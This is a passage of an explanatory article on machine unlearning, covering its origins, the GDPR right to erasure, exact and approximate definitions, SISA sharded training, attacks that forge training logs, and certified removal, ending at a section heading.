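# Why definitions of unlearning built for classifiers break down for generative models

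## What is machine unlearning, and why was it wanted?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a machine-learning model learned in training. In the field's early years, researchers tried to remove a set of records, usually one person's data, and success meant that the model behaved as though those records had never existed. Since about 2023, researchers have also used the word for making a chatbot or an image generator forget a novel, a public figure, a painter's style, or how to make a biological weapon. The original standard of success is clear for records, but researchers disagree about whether it makes sense for these newer targets.

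### What training leaves behind

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works. The procedure starts from random values and draws a record from the training data, such as a labelled photograph, a patient's file or a web page. It measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer (the "loss") and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It then repeats these steps many times with more records. At the end only the parameters remain, and nobody can identify which ones a particular record produced, because nearly every record has slightly changed nearly every parameter.

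A classifier uses its parameters to choose from a fixed list of labels, such as cat or dog, or malicious or harmless. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich gave the words "Harry Potter studies" to a version of Llama 2, Meta's language model. The most likely next tokens were "magic" at 22%, "at" at 17% and "the" at 9%. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each step is a classification, since the vocabulary of tokens is also a fixed list, but repeating the step can produce a practically unlimited number of texts.

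*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that unlearning may change a classifier's answer from cat to dog, but the set of possible answers generally stays the same. A language model, by contrast, can produce the same fact in a plain sentence, in a rhyme, in Finnish, or as a step in an argument about something else.

A model can reproduce a training record's label through memorisation or generalisation. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a cat photograph mislabelled "chair". A model trained on that photograph can learn to answer "chair" for it, while a model trained on everything else would not, so the first model has memorised the record. If the photograph were an ordinary one labelled "cat", a model that never saw it would probably still label it correctly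 by generalising from other cat photographs.

In 2020 the researcher Vitaly Feldman measured this contrast with a score, defined as the probability that a model trained with the record gives the recorded label minus the probability that a model trained without it does. If those probabilities were 95% and 2% for the photograph mislabelled "chair", the score would be 0.93. For the ordinary cat photograph both might be 98%, and the score would be zero. Deleting the mislabelled photograph would therefore change the model's prediction for it far more than deleting the ordinary one would.

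### Forgetting data "and their lineages"

The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They observed that computer systems keep deriving new data from old. Backup systems copy photographs, analytics systems compute statistics from clicks, and learning algorithms turn both into models. Cao and Yang called the whole network of derived data the original data's lineage, and wanted systems capable of "forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly". Deleting the original often doesn't remove its effects. One member of their laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The owner's phone kept receiving news about the show even after the owner had deleted the search record.

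Privacy was one of their reasons, and they had evidence that models leak. Earlier researchers had watched the recommendations on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, and inferred six purchases per user with 90% accuracy, for over a million users. Security was another. An attacker who slips bad samples into the training data of a malware detector can blind it, and the operator then needs the detector to forget them. (The *Jeopardy!* episode stood for a third reason, mere usability.)

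Cao and Yang judged whether a system had forgotten data by comparing it with the same system retrained from scratch without that data. Their measure, "completeness", is the share of test inputs on which the two systems give the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. If the retrained system makes a mistake, the unlearned one should make it too.

Their method works by arranging for the model to depend on the data only through a small number of sums. Take a malware detector that relies on naive Bayes, a simple statistical method. It needs to know how often malicious programs contain a certain feature, and gets this by dividing the number of malicious samples with the feature, $N_{F,L}$, by the number of malicious samples, $N_L$. To forget one malicious sample that has the feature, the operator subtracts one from each count:

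$$\frac{N_{F,L}}{N_L} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{N_{F,L}-1}{N_L-1}$$

The result is exactly what retraining would have given. On an independent re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took a day and two hours, while unlearning took just under a second and gave identical predictions. On a spam filter for social networks, which required other techniques, the agreement was 99.4%.

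Neural networks have no such counts. Cao and Yang hoped to cover iterative training too, by subtracting the record's contribution and resuming from the old state. Bourtoule and colleagues objected that this method loses its guarantee when each training step depends on earlier ones, and that no efficient version exists for deep networks. Training also uses random starting values and a random order of records, so two runs on the same data give different parameters. Comparing a model trained with a record to one trained without it therefore doesn't isolate that record's influence.

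### The right to erasure, and the price of retraining

European law made the problem pressing. Cao and Yang reported that Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014, after the European Union's highest court ruled on the "right to be forgotten". Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) then gave individuals the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, such as when they withdraw consent or the organisation no longer needs the data. The right has exceptions, including freedom of expression and some kinds of research.

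Article 17 does not mention models. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering both the stored record and any model trained on it, but Bogen and colleagues, who include several law professors, warn that this reading "is still very much up for debate". At its strictest, it would require deleting a model trained on thousands of people's data because one person asked, which they consider extreme. Machine-learning researchers asked whether it would be enough to remove that person's contribution and leave the rest.

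The question also mattered outside technology companies. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them had received from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Ginart and colleagues describe the task as deleting patient $i$ from a diagnostic model trained on $n$ patients, so that the model looks as if it had learned from only the other $n-1$.

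Most later work extends this framing from one patient to any set of records. Let $D$ be all the training data. The forget set, $S$, is the set of training records named in a deletion request. The retain set, $D \setminus S$, is the rest of the training data. The retrained model is trained from scratch, by the same procedure, on the retain set only. Unlearning in this original sense (record removal, for short) means turning the existing model into one that nobody could distinguish from a retrained model. "Distinguish" needs a mathematical definition here.

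Retraining satisfies this trivially, but it takes a lot of computation. The small, seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich used took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train, and a popular service might receive deletion requests every day. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and retraining only the one that had seen the deleted record. This sped up retraining by a factor of 4.63 on a dataset of shopping records but only 1.36 on ImageNet, a large image collection, where accuracy also fell. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) observes that special pipelines like this don't help with a model that has already been trained and deployed in the ordinary way.

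The cost of retraining may be a less decisive reason for unlearning than it looks. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) notes that many developers retrain their models periodically anyway to keep them competitive, and could collect deletion requests and satisfy them all in the next run. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether a wait of up to a year is "undue delay." But waiting for the next run only works if the developer knows which records to leave out, and for the newer requests those records are often hard to identify.

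### From "delete my record" to "forget this"

Eldan and Russinovich set out to make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books, and their paper sits right on the line between the old request and the new. Their stated aim is the classical one: approximate the model that retraining without the books would have produced. Yet they also describe the goal as forgetting the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", and they judged success largely by whether the model could still come up with Potter material. After 120 steps of further training, the probability of "magic" as the next token after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero, and that of the bland "the" had climbed to 57%. The procedure took about one hour of processor time. (*The Boy Who Survived* (2024) soon replied that removing Harry Potter "is harder than reported".)

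These two aims differ because reviews, fan fiction and film summaries are all over the internet, so a model retrained without the novels would presumably still associate Harry Potter with magic. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the same example to distinguish a forget set (the Harry Potter books) from a concept (Harry Potter).

Other requests don't specify any documents. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, by the count in *ICCU* (2026). Unlearning succeeds on this test if the model does badly on these questions, and researchers check separately that it still does well on general ones. The test doesn't require anyone to identify which training documents taught the model the hazardous material. That would be hard because, according to *ICCU*,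 the material overlaps substantially with the general text on which developers train their models.

Requests to forget a person are also hard to define. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask in *Position* what "forget Stephen King" would cover. It could mean his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Similarly, it is unclear whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Even a clearly defined fact can come from training records that nobody has identified, so a forget set assembled for convenience may miss some of them, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

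Part of the confusion comes from people wanting different things from unlearning. Liu separates access revocation, where the data was in some sense on loan and the owner wants it back, from model correction, where the model has learned something bad and the developer wants to fix it. A developer worried about weapons wants concept removal, which takes out a whole fact, subject or behaviour, regardless of whose documents it came from and including whatever the model learned from records nobody named. Or the developer may settle for output suppression, which only makes the model less likely to produce the material. Bogen and colleagues stress that a person's request to delete training data may have nothing to do with what the model can output.

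The difference between removing records and removing the problem they cause was already visible in 2015. An operator who discovers half of an attacker's planted samples wants to remove the whole attack, but removing the influence of that half may not be enough. If the operator could find all the planted samples, though, removing them also removed the attack.

### A chemist born in Trieste

An invented case shows how much the two can differ. A chemist was born in Trieste, and this fact appears in forty documents in a language model's training data, including encyclopaedia entries, interviews and prize announcements. One of the forty is a page from the chemist's old personal website. The chemist asks the developer to delete that page.

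Suppose the chemist made the same request about an image classifier. Years ago the chemist uploaded a photograph of a cat, and it ended up, with the label "cat", in the training data of a model that tells cats from dogs. If the chemist now wants the photograph removed, there isn't much doubt that the developer should end up with the sort of model it would have had if the chemist had never uploaded it. That model will almost certainly still label the animal "cat", because it learned from many other photographs of cats. The chemist has no reason to object to this, having never asked for the classifier to stop recognising cats.

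With the language model, the request might mean deleting the document. The forget set then contains only that document, the other 39 stay in the retain set, and the developer must give the chemist a model that could have come from training without the deleted document. If this model answers "Trieste" when asked where the chemist was born, the unlearning has not failed.

The request might instead mean that the model should forget the birthplace. In that case the answer "Trieste" is a failure, however closely the model resembles a retrained one, and the 39 documents that the chemist never mentioned become part of the problem. "Please delete my page" could mean either. Article 17 does little to resolve this, because it grants a right to the erasure of "personal data concerning him or her", which describes the page and the birthplace equally well.

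## What does it mean to match a model retrained without the data?

Suppose the chemist from Trieste only wants the page deleted. The developer must then provide a model that nobody could distinguish from one retrained without the page. Comparing the two models' parameters can't show whether the developer has succeeded, because training is random and even two retrainings on the same retain set produce different parameters. The developer can at most match the probability distribution of models that retraining might produce. This requirement, retraining equivalence, has an exact form and an approximate one.

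### Exact unlearning

Ginart and colleagues wrote down the exact form in 2019. Let $A$ be the training procedure, including its random choices, so that $A(D)$ is a model drawn at random from those that training on $D$ can produce. Let $U$ be the unlearning procedure, which receives the trained model, the forget set and the data. It achieves exact unlearning if, for every dataset $D$ and every forget set $S$ within it,

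$$U(A(D), S, D) \;=_d\; A(D \setminus S)$$

The sign $=_d$ means "equal in distribution": any given kind of model is as probable on the left as on the right. (Ginart and colleagues stated this for one record at a time.)

Suppose retraining a tiny classifier always produces one of three models, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. An unlearning procedure that always returned the first model would fail to match retraining, even though retraining could have produced that model, because it would not return the three models with the same probabilities. This matters because the choice of model can reveal information about the deleted data. If the procedure returned the third model only when the deleted patient had diabetes, anyone holding the third model would know the diagnosis.

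Ginart and colleagues count stored partial calculations as part of the model, so a developer can't meet the definition by removing a record's influence from the parameters while keeping it in a separate file. Some systems meet the definition easily. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training records themselves and labels a new image by looking up the most similar ones, so deleting a record from the list is enough. Meeting the definition doesn't guarantee privacy, however. Ginart and colleagues point out that a procedure that published its entire training set would support exact deletion.

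### Allowing a small difference

For most neural networks, nobody knows how to achieve exact equality without retraining at least part of the model. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, therefore adopted a looser standard that Ginart and colleagues had sketched. In the notation used here, $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible outcomes,

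$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D) \in R] + \delta$$

$R$ can be any collection of models, such as all those that label a certain photograph "cat". $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, $\delta$ (delta) allows a small additional difference between them, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. The first inequality stops an outcome from being much more probable after unlearning than after retraining, and the second stops it from being much less probable. Setting both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to zero gives exact unlearning.

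If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an outcome that has probability 0.30 after retraining must have a probability between $0.30 / 1.105 \approx 0.271$ and $0.30 \times 1.105 \approx 0.332$ after unlearning, since $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$. With $\delta = 0$, an outcome that retraining never produces must also never occur after unlearning. If $\delta$ were 0.01, it could occur up to one time in a hundred.

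The inequalities come from differential privacy, a standard under which a procedure's output hardly depends on any single record. A model trained to that standard needs little or no further unlearning, since each record's influence is already small. Bourtoule and colleagues didn't accept this as deletion, because they wanted a deleted record to have no influence at all. Under differential privacy every record keeps a small, non-zero influence, and a model trained with $\varepsilon$ set to zero would learn nothing.

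Whether a small remaining influence from the deleted data matters depends on why the person asked for deletion. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a patient who fears exposure loses very little privacy, but someone who wants their contribution withdrawn on principle hasn't quite got what they asked for.

Differential privacy also protects every record in advance, including the great majority that nobody will ask to delete, and this makes it harder to keep the model accurate. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) measures the effect by how many of $n$ records a developer can delete while the model stays accurate on new data. For convex models (roughly, those whose loss has no local minimum worse than the global one), the paper's unlearning procedure handles on the order of $n/d^{1/4}$ deletions, where $d$ is the dimension of the problem. Differentially private learning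 in general guarantees only $n/d^{1/2}$. With $d = 10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, these amount to a tenth and a hundredth of the data, respectively.

### Parameters, outputs and what the developer keeps

The set $R$ can describe parameters or outputs. Matching the distribution of parameters is the stronger requirement, because a model computes its outputs from its parameters, so if the parameters match in distribution, the outputs do too. The reverse isn't true, since different parameters can produce the same outputs. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but leaves every output the same.

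Yoon and colleagues allow either kind of comparison, provided the reference is always a model retrained on the retain set. To compare language models by their outputs, though, researchers must first choose which prompts to send and which rule to use to turn the model's probabilities into text. Researchers who choose differently may disagree about whether the same model has unlearned.

Neel and colleagues distinguish the model a developer publishes from the internal state the developer saves for handling the next deletion request. Their stricter standard, "perfect" unlearning, requires both to match retraining. Under the weaker standard, only the published model must match, and the developer may keep a secret version that doesn't. Their algorithms run faster or work on more kinds of convex model under the weaker standard, but it protects a deleted record only while the saved version remains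 secret.

The reference model can also be defined in different ways. Many unlearning procedures finish by adding random noise to the parameters, so their results would differ from a plain retrained model even if the deleted data had no remaining influence. Neel and colleagues apply the same final step to both models being compared. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines the reference as a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning procedure, with an empty deletion request. On its own, this definition has a flaw, because a procedure that ignores its input and always returns the same useless model would satisfy it perfectly. Sekhari and colleagues also require accuracy on new data, which rules this out.

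### SISA training

The split training that Bourtoule and colleagues devised to reduce the computation needed for retraining, called SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated"), also meets the exact definition. In their main experiments, the developer divides the data at random into 20 equal shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information shared between them. A record can therefore influence only the model whose shard contains it. To classify a new image, the system runs all 20 models on it and takes a majority vote on the label.

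Slicing saves more time within each shard. The developer cuts the shard into, say, 50 slices, trains on the first, saves the parameters, continues training on the first two together, saves again, and repeats this until all 50 are included. If someone asks to delete a record in slice 31 of shard 7, the developer removes it, goes back to the parameters saved after slice 30, and trains onward from there. The other 19 models were not trained on the record, so they stay as they are.

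With 20 equal shards, one deletion therefore means retraining a model on at most 5% of the data. By Bourtoule and colleagues' formula, starting from the right slice cuts the average cost to about 67% of retraining the whole shard, or 3.4% of training everything. That would be a speed-up of nearly thirty, but their three main results lie between one and five, and a test with only four requests, on a smaller version of ImageNet, gave about eight. The difference comes from handling several requests at once. If $K$ requests fall at random among $m$ shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

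$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{K}$$

and this grows quickly:

| Dataset | Requests in the batch | Expected share of 20 shards affected | Measured speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 34% | 4.63 | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 60% | 2.45 | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 labels) | 39 | 86% | 1.36 | 19.45 points |

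At 60 requests the share reaches 95%, which is why Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops being worthwhile once there are more than three requests per shard. They argue that real requests are much rarer than this, at around one per million records.

The accuracy loss is harder to dismiss. Accuracy on ImageNet here means how often the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. Each of the 20 models trains on a twentieth of the data, which leaves few examples of each of the thousand labels. Averaging the models' confidence in each label, instead of counting votes, recovered about four percentage points. Starting from a network already trained on public images helped much more, cutting the loss to under one point with ten shards on a smaller image collection. But the deletion guarantee then covers only the data added on top of the public images, a limitation that Bourtoule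 and colleagues had themselves criticized in a rival method. The developer also has to run 20 models for every prediction and store up to a thousand saved states.

A developer can't add SISA to an existing model, because the record to be removed has affected every part of an ordinary network and no saved state exists from before the network was trained on it. The developer would have to train a sharded model from the start, and could leave the record out when doing so.

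The final vote is also a problem outside classification. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applied SISA to models that estimate the results of database queries or generate synthetic data, and found that a majority vote made no sense for them. It instead added up the 20 models' answers to a query, or generated samples from each model and pooled them.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) confirms that SISA is exact as long as people don't choose their deletions in response to the published models. Its unlearned models then have the same distribution as retrained ones, as Bourtoule and colleagues' formal definition requires. Neel and colleagues thought SISA's standard weaker than their own because the result need only be a model that retraining could have produced, and Bourtoule and colleagues do use language like this outside their formal definition. If people do choose deletions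 in response to the models, the guarantee can fail. For example, people might ask for deletion when the system seems to have memorised their records. Which records it memorised depends partly on how the data were randomly divided into shards, so the division that remains after the deletions is no longer a typical random one, whereas retraining from scratch would draw a fresh one. Choosing the shards independently of one another helps to restore a guarantee.

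*Forget Unlearning* shows that in this situation even full retraining may not protect a deleted record. For example, a shop's published model might reveal that one customer bought a medicine, and a dozen friends might delete their own records in alarm. If the customer then asks for deletion too, the shop retrains the model without the customer's record. But the friends' records are missing because of what that record revealed, so the retain set still carries a trace of it. The definition wrongly assumes that the retain set carries no such trace.

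### Why the definition suited classifiers

These problems were minor for the classifiers of 2019 to 2021. The requests named discrete records, such as a photograph or a row in a table, so everybody agreed on what the forget set contained. Retraining was also practical, which matters because comparing distributions requires many runs. Telling a probability of 0.30 from one of 0.332 with reasonable confidence takes around 1,700 runs of the unlearning procedure and as many of retraining. That is tedious but possible for a digit classifier that trains in minutes, and infeasible even for the small version of Llama 2.

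The fixed list of labels made agreement easy to measure. An experimenter could show both sets of models the same images and count how often each label came up, without deciding whether two differently worded answers meant the same thing.

A model that matches one retrained without the data can still give correct answers about the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a shape classifier that must unlearn two circles and a star. The retain set has many other circles but few other stars, so a retrained model still recognises the two deleted circles but gets the deleted star wrong. A correctly unlearned model does the same. Unlearning should remove only the extra knowledge the model gained from training on those three records.

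Suppose that 98% of retrained models label the chemist's deleted cat photograph "cat". With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the share of models that label it anything else can rise from 2% to at most about 2.2% after unlearning, so at least about 97.8% of unlearned models must still get the photograph right. A procedure that trained the classifier to fail on it would badly violate the definition, and the conspicuous error could reveal which record had been deleted.

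### Can the weights prove that a record is gone?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raised the first serious objection to the definition in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They argued that training with or without a record can produce the same parameters, so nobody can prove unlearning from the parameters alone. Two of them, Hengrui Jia and Nicolas Papernot, had also worked on the unlearning method SISA.

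Their argument relies on the fact that very different batches of records can produce nearly the same training step, because each step moves the parameters by the average of the adjustments computed for the records in its batch. Suppose a dishonest developer has logged the parameters and batch at every training step, and receives a request to delete record $x$. For each step whose batch contained $x$, the developer searches the remaining data for another batch that would have produced almost the same step, and writes that batch into the log instead. The forged log is now a plausible record of training without $x$, and it ends in exactly the model the developer already had.

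Large batches make this easier. If the adjustments from single records have variance $\sigma^2$, the average over a batch of $b$ records has variance $\sigma^2/b$, and the probability that it lies further than a tolerance $\tau$ from the overall mean is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\tau^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this is 10% for batches of a thousand and 0.1% for batches of a hundred thousand. Two large batches from the same source will both be close to the mean, and therefore to each other. Thudi and colleagues prove that as batches grow without limit, the probability of a successful forgery approaches one for any tolerance above zero.

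They also tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For a training step that had used the unwanted image, they drew many random batches from the other images and kept the batch whose step ended closest to where the original had. In 100 trials with batches of a thousand, the forged step ended about $10^{-6}$ away from the original. When they restricted the search to a thousand images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error was still below $10^{-4}$.

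Thudi and colleagues concluded that approximate unlearning, as the field defined it, contradicts itself, because a developer could change nothing and claim success. Their argument is convincing against anyone who offers a set of parameters as proof, but less so against the definitions of Ginart and Neel, which compare the results of two procedures over many runs. A model trained on the cat photograph mislabelled "chair" might call it a chair 95% of the time, while a model retrained without it might do so 2% of the time. If the developer does nothing, the figure stays at 95%, and forging a training log doesn't bring it within a factor of 1.105 of 2%.

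Thudi and colleagues answer that the developer could also claim to have drawn batches by a method that makes the forged sequence as probable as the real one. But that would be a different training procedure from $A$, which the definition holds fixed. So the definition still works if somebody can check which procedure the developer really ran. Thudi and colleagues reach roughly the same conclusion. They hold that unlearning is a property of the algorithm and that a developer's claim to it is meaningful only under an outside audit.

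If unlearning means matching a model retrained without the data, duplicate records can make a deletion request nearly meaningless. When two people contributed identical records and one asks for deletion, the developer can leave the model almost unchanged, because the retrained model would still learn from the other copy. This is a minor issue with photographs, but it matters more for language models, because the same passage often appears on many websites in their training data.

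### How hard is forging in practice?

Later researchers mostly accepted the reasoning but disputed whether it holds in practice. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta and colleagues (2023) found conditions under which a training step provably could not have come from a different set of records. An auditor can check these conditions on saved parameters, and every saved state they sampled met them. But their result covers perfect forgeries, so it helps only an auditor who can insist on zero error.

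Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, objected that honest developers can't always meet that standard. Computers round numbers, and a graphics card may add them in a different order each time, so repeating a training step gives slightly different parameters. They measured this noise and compared it with the errors left by forgeries. On the same kind of digit network that Thudi and colleagues had used, repeating a step on the same card changed the result by about $10^{-8}$, a hundredth of the $10^{-6}$ forgery error that looked tiny in 2021.

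The forging attacks did even worse when Suliman and colleagues ran them. When the forger had to replace an entire batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the noise at ordinary precision, and about 100 times the noise in the least precise number format they tried. Replacing a single record in a large batch was easier, and in that low-precision format the error was sometimes no bigger than the noise. But the error varied enormously with the record and the stage of training. A record that the model already handles well barely changes the parameters, so almost any similar record can replace it. Early in training the same record changes them a lot, and the forger has to replace it every time it appears.

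An auditor still has to decide how much error to accept. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who sets the limit at $10^{-8}$, the noise on the auditor's own graphics card, and then checks an honest developer who used a different model of card. Differences between the two cards can reach $10^{-6}$, so the auditor would reject a truthful log. Raising the limit to $10^{-6}$ would let through forgeries as close as those Thudi and colleagues reported. The auditor needs the developer's hardware, or good measurements of how it differs from their own. The experiments were also small, and the largest network had 5.7 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest Llama 2 model.

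In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved that the possible forged records, those whose effect on the parameters comes within $\tau$ of the target's, fill a volume of order at most $\tau^{(d-r)/2}$. Here $d$ is the number of values that describe a record, and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the record hardly changes its effect. For linear regression $r$ is 2, so with ten values per record and a tolerance of 0.01, the volume is of order at most $10^{-8}$. A forger is very unlikely to find such a record by chance and would have to construct one. Dixit and colleagues expect it to look odd enough for a statistical test to catch. That seems right for invented records, but the argument is weaker against a developer who assembles forged batches from real records, as Thudi and colleagues did, because each real record looks ordinary.

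Thudi and colleagues suggested verifiable computation, in which a developer supplies a cryptographic proof that it carried out a particular calculation. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops this for unlearning with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a checker verify the calculation without seeing the data. It also adds defences against the two known ways of forging, by searching random batches and by replacing the deleted record with its nearest neighbour of the same label. Proof of the calculation isn't enough, since a developer could honestly carry out the steps in a forged log. Thudi and colleagues therefore thought that an auditor would also need control over where the data came from. They expected verification to cost too much for most people who ask for a deletion, and suggested that a regulator could do it for them.

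## What does certified removal guarantee?

An auditor may be able to confirm which procedure a developer ran, but someone still has to show that the procedure removes a record's influence. Certified removal does this by proving, under stated assumptions, a bound on how far an unlearned model can differ from a retrained one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues named the idea in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) and worked it out for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. Their bound has the same $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ form as approximate unlearning.

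### Subtracting a record

A simple example is a model with one parameter, $w$, that estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Its loss for a number $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(w-z)^2$, which has slope $w - z$. Training sets $w$ to 4, where the four slopes add up to zero. The 10 contributes a slope of $4 - 10 = -6$, and the other three numbers contribute a total of $+6$.

Without the 10, nothing balances the $+6$, so $w$ has to fall. The size of the step depends on the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as $w$ moves. Each remaining number contributes a curvature of 1, for a total of 3. The step is therefore $(4-10)/3 = -2$, which takes $w$ from 4 to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

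This is a Newton step. With many parameters it becomes

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

where $w^*$ is the trained model's list of parameters, $\Delta$ is the gradient (the list of slopes) of the deleted record's share of the loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of the curvatures of the loss on the retained records.

With a squared loss, the Newton step gives exactly the retrained estimate because the curvature is the same everywhere. Most classifiers use a logistic loss, whose curvature changes with the prediction. Suppose a model estimates the log-odds of "yes" from four answers, three of them "yes". It predicts 75%, or a log-odds of 1.099. Retraining without one "yes" would give two out of three, or 66.7%, a log-odds of 0.693. The deleted answer's slope is $0.75 - 1 = -0.25$, and the three remaining answers have a curvature of $0.75 \times 0.25$ each, or 0.5625 together. Dividing the slope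 by the curvature gives a Newton step of $-0.444$, which lowers the log-odds to 0.654, or 65.8%. The step overshoots because the curvature increases as the log-odds fall, but the calculation uses the curvature at 75%.

The error shrinks quickly with more data. Deleting one "yes" from four answers leaves an error of about 0.039 in the log-odds. Deleting one from 400 answers in the same proportions leaves an error of about 0.000003, which is about 14,000 times smaller.

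### Hiding what is left

After an inexact removal step, the loss gradients of the retained records no longer sum exactly to zero. Guo and colleagues call the remainder the gradient residual, and even a tiny one can reveal that the deleted record was in the training data. They give the example of a linear model trained on data in which every record has a feature that no other record has. The weight on that feature is non-zero only if training included the record, so an unlearning method that shrinks the weight almost to zero still reveals that the record was used.

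Certified removal therefore adds noise during the original training, before anyone has asked for a deletion. The developer draws a random list of numbers $b$ and adds the term $b \cdot w$ to the loss, which tilts it in a random direction. Suppose unlearning leaves a residual $u$ under the tilt $b$. Retraining under the tilt $b - u$ would have produced exactly the same parameters. If $b$ and $b - u$ are about equally probable, an observer who sees the parameters but not the tilt can't tell which happened.

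If each number in $b$ comes from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the guarantee holds while the total residual is no longer than

$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, $c$ is about 4.4, so the noise must have a standard deviation at least 4.4 times the length of the residual. The residual can grow with each deletion, so the developer keeps a running total and retrains with fresh noise when the total reaches the limit set by the noise.

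The developer must take care when using the true residual to measure how much of the budget has been used, so Guo and colleagues prove upper limits on the residual. For logistic regression on $n$ records, a single removal leaves a residual of at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts this limit to a quarter, though too much regularisation makes the classifier worse. A second limit, which they compute from the actual data, was several orders of magnitude lower in a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, but still far above the true residual. Removing oddly shaped digits used much more of the budget than removing typical ones.

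The largest test used a million photographs of scenes. A network already trained on public images turned each photograph into a list of features, and the certificate covered only a linear classifier trained on those features. Accepting a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% let the developer delete over 10,000 photographs before having to retrain. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds to retrain the classifier. Another test used film reviews, with features from a language model called RoBERTa, and each deletion took 0.07 seconds. That certificate covers the film reviews but not the text RoBERTa was trained on. If the chemist's old website was in that text, its influence remains in the model.

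### How many records can go?

In Guo and colleagues' method, the residuals add up with each deletion. Neel and colleagues avoid this by replacing the Newton step with ordinary gradient descent. After each deletion, the developer takes a few steps from the current model on the remaining data, then adds Gaussian noise before publishing the result.

This works when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere and so has a single minimum. Each gradient step then cuts the distance to the minimum by a constant factor. If that factor were a half, the estimate in the mean example would go from 4 to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25. Any error left from one deletion keeps shrinking during the next, so the developer can process any number of requests without the model becoming less accurate or each deletion becoming much slower. Each step still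 has to go through the remaining data.

Sekhari and colleagues define a model's deletion capacity as the largest number of worst-case deletions for which its expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best achievable. The advantage over differential privacy reported earlier (capacity of order $n/d^{1/4}$ instead of $n/d^{1/2}$) comes from the Newton step. When $m$ of $n$ records are deleted, the step's result differs from the retrained model by an amount of order $m^2/n^2$, and the noise only has to mask that difference. Differentially private training has to mask the whole effect of the $m$ records, which is of order $m/n$. If 1% of the data is deleted, these amounts are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds on deletion capacity for methods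 based on differential privacy.

Deletions can bias the remaining data, which limits every unlearning method. Suppose the records are coin flips, half of them ones, and everyone who asks for deletion contributed a one. Subtracting those records from the mean is easy and exact, but the new mean is too low, as it would be after retraining. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems the capacity is at most a fixed fraction of $n$, even for a method with access to all the undeleted records.

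### Would a large language model qualify?

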